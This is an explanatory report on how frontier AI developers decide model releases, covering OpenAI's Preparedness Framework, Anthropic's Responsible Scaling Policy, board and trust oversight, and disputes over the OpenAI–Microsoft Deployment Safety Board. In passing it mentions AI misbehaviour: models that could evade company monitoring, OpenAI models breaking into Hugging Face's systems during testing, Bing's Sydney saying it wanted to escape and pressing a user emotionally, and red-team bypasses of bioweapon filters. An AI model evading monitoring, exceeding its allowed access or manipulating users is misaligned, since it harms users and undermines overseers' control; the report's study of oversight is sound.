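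The change in the limit is smaller than it sounds, because the beta's limit applied to the score with safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards brought its score down to medium, and it suggested that limiting access to trusted users might be enough.

The more important change was in how OpenAI judges safeguards. Under the beta, testers ran the same evaluations with and without safeguards, and the risk level with safeguards had to be medium or lower. In version 2, OpenAI calls it a flawed approach to rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards. This objection is reasonable because a model that refuses every question in a test will get a low score, but an attacker may still find a question that it answers.

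OpenAI replaced the second score with a judgement by the SAG about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it should reach, but the framework doesn't set those levels or require OpenAI to hold a release when a safeguard misses one. Under the old rule, a failing score blocked release, but the score came from a poor test. The new approach allows for better tests, though two people could disagree about whether the same results show that the safeguards are sufficient.

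The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Stein-Perlman thought version 2 had a more sensible structure and explained more clearly how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it needed to be that the safeguards worked, and Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

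OpenAI also loosened some outside checks. In 2023, it promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations and that the SAG would call for a safety drill at least once a year. Under version 2, outsiders test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The company gave the drills a lower priority and said it would continuously red-team its safeguards instead.

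Version 2 also stopped tracking persuasion. Under the beta, a finding that a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would have triggered the Critical duties. OpenAI now handles such findings through its usage rules and misuse investigations, outside the SAG's formal process.

### The board's safety committee

The board does much of its oversight through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which at first made recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of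 Sony.

Company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee oversees launches and can delay one until OpenAI has dealt with the safety concerns. OpenAI's 2024 announcement didn't make clear whether the committee could order a delay by itself. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review decisions and require information from leadership, but the power to reverse those decisions belongs to the board.

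The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. In principle, it could therefore stop a release that the chief executive had approved or require one that the chief executive had refused.

The board's power to reverse a release decision is less useful once the model is out, and OpenAI doesn't promise a waiting period between decision and launch. If directors hear about a problem a week after release, they can have the model withdrawn, but they can't undo harm that users have already done with it. If OpenAI has published the weights, withdrawing the model won't recover every copy.

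For this reason, the SSC's sources of information matter as much as its formal powers. If all its information came from leadership, the people whose decisions it reviews would control what it knew. OpenAI has partly addressed this by promising the committee more than briefings. It also promised regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and regular contact with its safety and security teams. A member of those teams could use that contact to mention a finding that was missing from the official reports. The SSC and the board also reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the committee has taken part in at least one launch.

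By 2026, the SSC was a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure. In the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has its own duty to oversee the most serious risks. OpenAI still refers readers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for the details of how it decides on releases.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG and the board both rely on staff who can recognise a catastrophic risk and explain it. In the 2023 beta, this was the job of the Preparedness team, which ran evaluations, forecast new dangers and proposed safeguards.

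In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. According to the report, the company made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

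OpenAI denied the report on August 18. A spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

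The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate subjects, but differ over whether those people still make up a team. Constantin's main concern was that no single team had an overview of every subject any more. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has an overview of all three areas, and under the framework the SAG should have one too. Reporting to the head of safety should also give the three leaders some distance from the people responsible for launch dates.

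Dividing work among specialists by subject could still cause problems when a finding spans more than one subject. OpenAI warns that a model that is highly skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods could evade the company's monitoring, and that OpenAI might then lose track of every other risk. A specialist in only one of these abilities might not see how dangerous the combination is.

Even if the Financial Times was right, the reorganisation wouldn't have violated the framework. The beta version gave the Preparedness team specific duties, but version 2 doesn't assign the reports to any particular team, so OpenAI can change who prepares the evidence without changing its published rules.

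### The revision promised in August 2026

On the same day as its denial, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The announcement followed a cyberattack in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds OpenAI had imagined then. OpenAI wanted the new framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as at release. Alignment means getting a model to behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

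OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by late November. The posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include updated rules for model behaviour and a new system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers protections during research, internal use and public release, which is much of what the revision was supposed to cover. But the post explains the company's practices and doesn't replace the framework's rules on who decides.

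The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before the update, and on September 1 OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. The company had introduced stricter controls for Astra in August, including stronger isolation and monitoring whenever the model used tools. It wrote these controls after seeing Astra's results and while preparing to release the model, so they weren't a limit set in advance, although OpenAI could argue that they amounted to the missing Critical standard.

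OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the SAG, the chief executive or the board, so readers can't tell what the SAG recommended, who made the decision, or whether the directors reviewed it before OpenAI told the public that Astra was ready.

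## Who approves releases at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI leaves the release decision to its chief executive or a delegate. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, sets out how the two make the decision. It seems to have still been the latest version in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

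### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations, and interprets unclear wording in the policy. Approval and interpretation matter most for a red team with a critical finding. The RSO can settle a disagreement between teams about whether the policy covers the finding.

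Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle has an escalation procedure, but Anthropic's policy has none for a disagreement between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive. Since the two decide jointly, either can presumably stop a release by refusing to approve it. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO, and an RSO whom the chief executive could replace would find it hard to keep refusing.

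In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan knows the models well, and a co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But a chief science officer also has a large stake in the research that produces the models, so he isn't independent enough of the release schedule to make a rule for stopping releases credible.

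### The Risk Report procedure

Anthropic sets out its main judgements about catastrophic risk in Risk Reports. These are public documents, with some redactions, that cover every model the company has released and some that only its staff use. For each kind of danger, the staff assess how much risk remains after safeguards. They also explain whether they think the benefits justify it. The procedure has four steps:

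1. Draft. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the report.
2. Criticism. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. Approval. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the criticism attached. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
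4. Notice. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body with oversight powers over the company.

Attaching the criticism to the report is the most useful feature, because it makes the criticism harder to lose on its way to decision-makers than NASA's O-ring warnings were. If a tester objects to the draft, there is a fair chance that directors will eventually read the objection. At least 200 employees also see the complete report and could notice a missing finding. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance saw it, but Anthropic now gives most of them a version with a few redactions, because some of the material is very sensitive.

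Anthropic's directors normally hear about a release decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have made it. The directors can object, but the executives don't have to wait for them.

The LTBT has more power over the choice of Anthropic's directors than over releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trust could therefore replace directors who tolerated reckless releases, but this would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust some quicker tools, including regular briefings and the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

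Commentators question how well the trust would hold up in a conflict. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out that outside shareholders can't sue to enforce the trust's terms unless they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. Sharma also asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, a question the policy leaves open.

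### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both give explicit approval if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what comparable systems already impose. Suppose staff conclude that a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, even with the planned safeguards. The chief executive and the RSO can approve the report by themselves if the company goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh that danger, but not if its main reason is that two rivals already sell models that provide the same help.

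Requiring more signatures for the marginal-risk argument makes sense because every developer in a crowded market can make it, and it gets easier to make as the market gets more dangerous. When Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on this argument, its report must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

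The board and the trust have to approve only when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does. This is a weak point because interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties, so the executives may be able to decide for themselves whether they need anyone else's approval. The directors would still receive the report afterwards and could dispute the executives' interpretation.

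In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts these approvals among the few commitments in version 3 that seem to matter, but thinks the policy ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is mostly right, although the chief executive and the RSO can't change it alone. They propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

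### From version 2.2 to version 3

Anthropic's earlier rules were much closer to a stop-ship criterion. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The company defined capability thresholds and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model needed the third level, ASL-3, its safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming before the company gave the general public access. A red team that broke those safeguards therefore showed that the model didn't meet a written condition for release.

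On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does, including its competitors. If a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

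Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Readers still came to see the policy as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

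If a strict rule forces a company to stop when a model crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

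Even so, the argument about competitors doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the rule in February. Version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic could have kept the commitment until that happened and then publicly explained the exception, which would have required identifying a particular competitor and danger. Version 3 instead removes the general commitment in advance.

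The change also matters outside the company because frameworks of this kind are a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. GovAI calls version 3 a substantial update, but notes that it keeps procedural commitments found in all earlier versions, such as appointing an RSO. Version 3 drops the original promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

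Anthropic did keep two commitments to delay, and both depend on its competitors:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Competitors are careful. If every developer with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

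This list omits a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic expects. The company clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, so dropping the rule evidently didn't make it unwilling to pause. But the executives who choose a pause can also choose when to end it, and a red team that disagrees can no longer point to a rule that requires executives to wait.

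### The "highly capable" threshold and outside review

The commitments to delay depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and development. That happens if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly a large part of the reason that progress has doubled in speed, with further acceleration likely.

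According to Zinner, Anthropic announced in a filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met it, although this assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic yet has a "highly capable" model, and so whether the duties that come with having one have begun.

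METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. It calculated from unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

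Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. An outside reviewer could therefore expose a bad decision, but probably not in time to prevent it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust see the report.

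Reviewers also need the freedom to publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and more limited review, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't remove anything. The policy's terms for a full review are better because they bar reviewers only from revealing confidential information.

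### A finding made days before a launch

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model, so most launches fall between reports. Suppose it publishes one on March 1 and plans to launch a model on April 1. On March 28 the red team finds a new way past the filters that stop the model from helping people make biological weapons.

The four-step procedure doesn't start again. The RSO still has to approve the deployment, and the finding should go to the RSO. If the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks at release, for example in the system card. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to have that analysis critiqued internally or to notify the board. The directors and the trust would be guaranteed a full account only in the next Risk Report, between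 June 1 and September 1. By then, the public would have been using the model for two to five months.

The wait can be longer because a Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date may not be covered until the next report, about seven months later. For the August 2026 report, the date was July 15. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

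The policy does give the RSO a standard to apply on March 28. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it built against these weapons. If the new attack shows that the filters fall short, releasing the model unchanged would break that promise. But the policy lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in the next Risk Report. Anthropic says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

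The August report shows how late such a disclosure can be. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that these filters had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded one of its conclusions from February. The reporting rule did inform the public, and such a rule can correct a judgement after the fact, but it couldn't have warned anyone deciding on a release in the meantime.

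There is a good argument for separating the reports from launches. Anthropic found under its first policy that testing every three months pushed teams to evaluate often rather than well, and a report written on launch week's timetable would probably be worse. The company also has faster checks. According to Sharma's summary of its share filing, the Frontier Red Team analyses every model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Based on the results, the company can delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work.

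These checks could get a late finding to a director in time, but the policy doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic could fix most of this problem by requiring the RSO to tell the board before launch about any unresolved critical finding.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published shorter frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so some details may have changed since.

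Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a "critical capability level". They can't make the model generally available until a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies: two safety councils inside Google DeepMind and a compliance council at Google. It didn't specify which of them would make the final decision, or give the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a role. Google DeepMind also warned in that version that its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for version 3 of its own policy.

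Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) is clearer about who decides. Staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. They send the results with a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. To recommend release, staff have to argue that safeguards have brought the risk down to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, and doesn't make this depend on what competitors do. Its board oversees the framework but has no set role in individual releases.

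Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), the company stops developing a model it rates as critical risk and doesn't release one it rates as high risk. A leadership team reads the evidence, then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a finding that it gives dangerous help carries less weight if people could do the same thing with tools they already have. Meta therefore considers marginal risk when it rates a model, whereas Anthropic treats it as a reason to bring in the board.

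xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) has the most measurable criteria and the least information about who applies them. To deploy a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden requests in a test set, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone can check whether a score meets those limits. They are also lenient. If a model answered 5% of forbidden requests, someone who made 60 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI planned to make named staff responsible for particular risks, but didn't identify a person or committee that approves a release.

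None of the six developers gives its red team the power to hold a release.

| Developer and version | Who reviews | Who decides | Role of the board | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Its safety committee can demand reports | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts and critics, sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Gets each Risk Report after approval | Chief executive or RSO; also the board or LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
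| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Governance body | The same body | None specified | The governance body |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess and rate the model | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | General oversight | Those executives or delegates |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Leadership team | None specified | The leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Staff responsible for each risk | Not specified | None specified | Not specified, but there are numerical limits |

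## The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board and what directors were told

Of the six frameworks, only OpenAI's expressly lets the board of directors reverse a release decision. To use that power, the directors must learn of a decision early enough to change it, and from someone other than the executive who made it. An executive who has approved a launch may leave out an objection, or mention it only as a minor detail, without meaning to deceive anyone.

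Several former OpenAI directors say they lacked this kind of information in 2022 and 2023. Much of the dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel separate from OpenAI's board of directors that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review powerful models before release.

### A joint gate for two companies

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI (2023) stated in an update for that year's AI safety summit in the UK that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. If a release gate had covered only OpenAI, the models could therefore still have reached the public through Microsoft.

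Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the DSB's processes dated to 2021, when it expected to need a thorough safety review before any law required one. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably included adding it to a search engine. Staff prepared documents for the review, which covered what the model could do. Microsoft had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

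OpenAI's update describes a panel that reviewed decisions to deploy a model, not earlier decisions about whether to train one. The panel put heavy emphasis on adversarial testing. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review, so the others Microsoft mentioned presumably came later.

The update also describes some of the red-team evidence on GPT-4. Testers put the same questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't enough by itself to let someone acquire such weapons. Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them, and could write realistic phishing messages if given enough background on the target. After those results, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious hacking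 requests and expanded its monitoring.

OpenAI wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold, which sounds like a veto over both companies. But neither company's account names the members or explains what would happen if the two sides disagreed or one of them launched without approval. The membership and voting rules don't seem to be public. Since Microsoft already had the weights, OpenAI had to rely on Microsoft to comply if the board refused approval.

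The reviews may also have been fairly rough at first. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, gave a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial that year, reported Toner's view that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy because developers had no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe.

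### The test in India

In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot code-named Sydney in India, and users were already complaining about it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. One user wrote on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft has changed its account of which model powered this chatbot. In February 2023, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The statement did not make clear whether Microsoft had switched to a newer model by November 2022.

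Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made a more serious allegation in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished. Some OpenAI employees believed that a version of Bing being tested in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get the DSB's approval for the test. He said the DSB learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the DSB reviewed and approved it.

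Other accounts contradicted Shaw. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, as Windows Central noted, that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India. The New Yorker investigated the episode in April 2026. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised the investigation.

Microsoft's confirmation is better evidence than Kokotajlo's second-hand account because the company was admitting something it had previously denied. It settles which model was used in the test, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have conceded that the test broke any rule. The evidence that it did comes mainly from people who worked at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks'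 *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

Microsoft might argue that a limited test wasn't a deployment, or that the DSB didn't yet exist in its final form. Shaw's mention of a predecessor suggests the second argument, but that argument is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the DSB's processes dated from 2021 and with OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as the first eligible model. The first argument is harder to assess because the companies haven't published the thresholds or their definition of deployment.

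It is also unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but nobody told its leaders about the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff.

Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it during the meeting. If he knew about the test, he had a chance to tell the directors and didn't; if he didn't know, the failure to report it occurred lower in the company. Either way, the directors learned of the test too late to prevent it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

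### OpenAI's warning and the new Bing

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 with a chat feature that ran on GPT-4 and other technologies (Microsoft, 2023). That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the then-unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) reports that OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down, warning that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses.

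The strange responses soon made the front page of the New York Times. In a long conversation with the columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was unhappily married.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. He may be right, but Microsoft had already tried the chatbot on the public. The Indian complaints had been online since November, and Semafor found that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, hadn't been aware of them. A user had in effect made a red-team finding and reported it to Microsoft, but no one there seems to have taken charge of it.

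Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. It relaxed the limit slightly within days (Popular Science, *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*). Microsoft also acknowledged that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". The limit was crude, but it didn't require retraining the model, so Microsoft could probably have launched with it if the complaints from India had reached the people preparing the release.

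Microsoft did take one useful precaution by first giving the new Bing to a limited group of users, which exposed far fewer people to the fault than a full launch would have.

If Shaw's account is accurate, a joint panel approved this release even though OpenAI had warned against hurrying it. The approval and the warning aren't necessarily inconsistent, since OpenAI's people could have thought the product premature but not dangerous enough to block. In its red-teaming of GPT-4, OpenAI listed the frontier risks as weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. A chatbot that insults people or declares its love for them fits none of these, so the DSB might have approved the new Bing even after a careful review.

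OpenAI said it did this red-teaming before it publicly released GPT-4 in March 2023. But Microsoft had made the model available to the public a month earlier, and in India several months before that. The companies' accounts don't make clear which tests were complete by either of those earlier dates.

### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a 2025 book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the book.

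Toner's public account is more general. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working. This fits Hagey's version but doesn't confirm the number of features. According to Fortune (2024), Toner also said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that this was why the directors took so long to act.

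Altman's statement about the three features could also have an innocent explanation. He may have confused the features that staff had submitted with those that the panel had approved, or repeated someone else's mistake. Hagey's account doesn't show that the panel had rejected the other two, since the panel might not have finished reviewing them. The panel's records could probably settle the matter, but the companies don't seem to have published them.

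Whatever the reason, the directors had received false assurance about two of the three features. They could check it if they had access to the records, which would show whether the panel had given its approval. They would have needed technical help to judge whether a model was safe. If the DSB had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, they wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's summary.

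The second dispute was about whether a model needed the safety board's approval. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no", Futurism reported.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, probably concerning the same conversation. Molo claimed that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board cannot accept such conduct. Musk's lawyers had engaged Schizer as an expert on nonprofit governance and asked him to assume their version of the facts was true, so his testimony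 supports the principle that directors need accurate reports about safety reviews but isn't evidence that Altman lied.

Directors may find it harder to detect a false claim that a model is exempt from review than a false claim that a panel approved it. They can ask to see the panel's decision when an executive reports an approval, but if the executive has told staff that no review is necessary, the panel may never open a file and directors may not know to ask.

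### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't publicly explain what they meant, and the episodes involving the DSB became public gradually over the next two and a half years.

The directors had other grievances. Toner said they hadn't known in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to get her removed from the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Toner, all four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

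Murati complained in her testimony about Altman's management, accusing him of "creating chaos" by telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and that they increasingly doubted whether they had meaningful oversight of the company's for-profit arm. It also reported her belief that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

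WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or security. This can be reconciled with what Toner and McCauley have said, because the directors could object to inaccurate reports about who had reviewed GPT-4 without thinking the model was dangerous. But the finding is evidence against the claim that they fired Altman simply to stop an unsafe release.

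Altman returned within days, after most of OpenAI's employees demanded it, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats (Fortune, 2026). The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive they no longer believed, but not enough support inside the company to make the decision last. There is also no sign that they reversed any of the disputed releases, which would have been a more modest step. By the time they learned of the problems, the India test had taken place and, if Molo is right, GPT-4 Turbo had been released.

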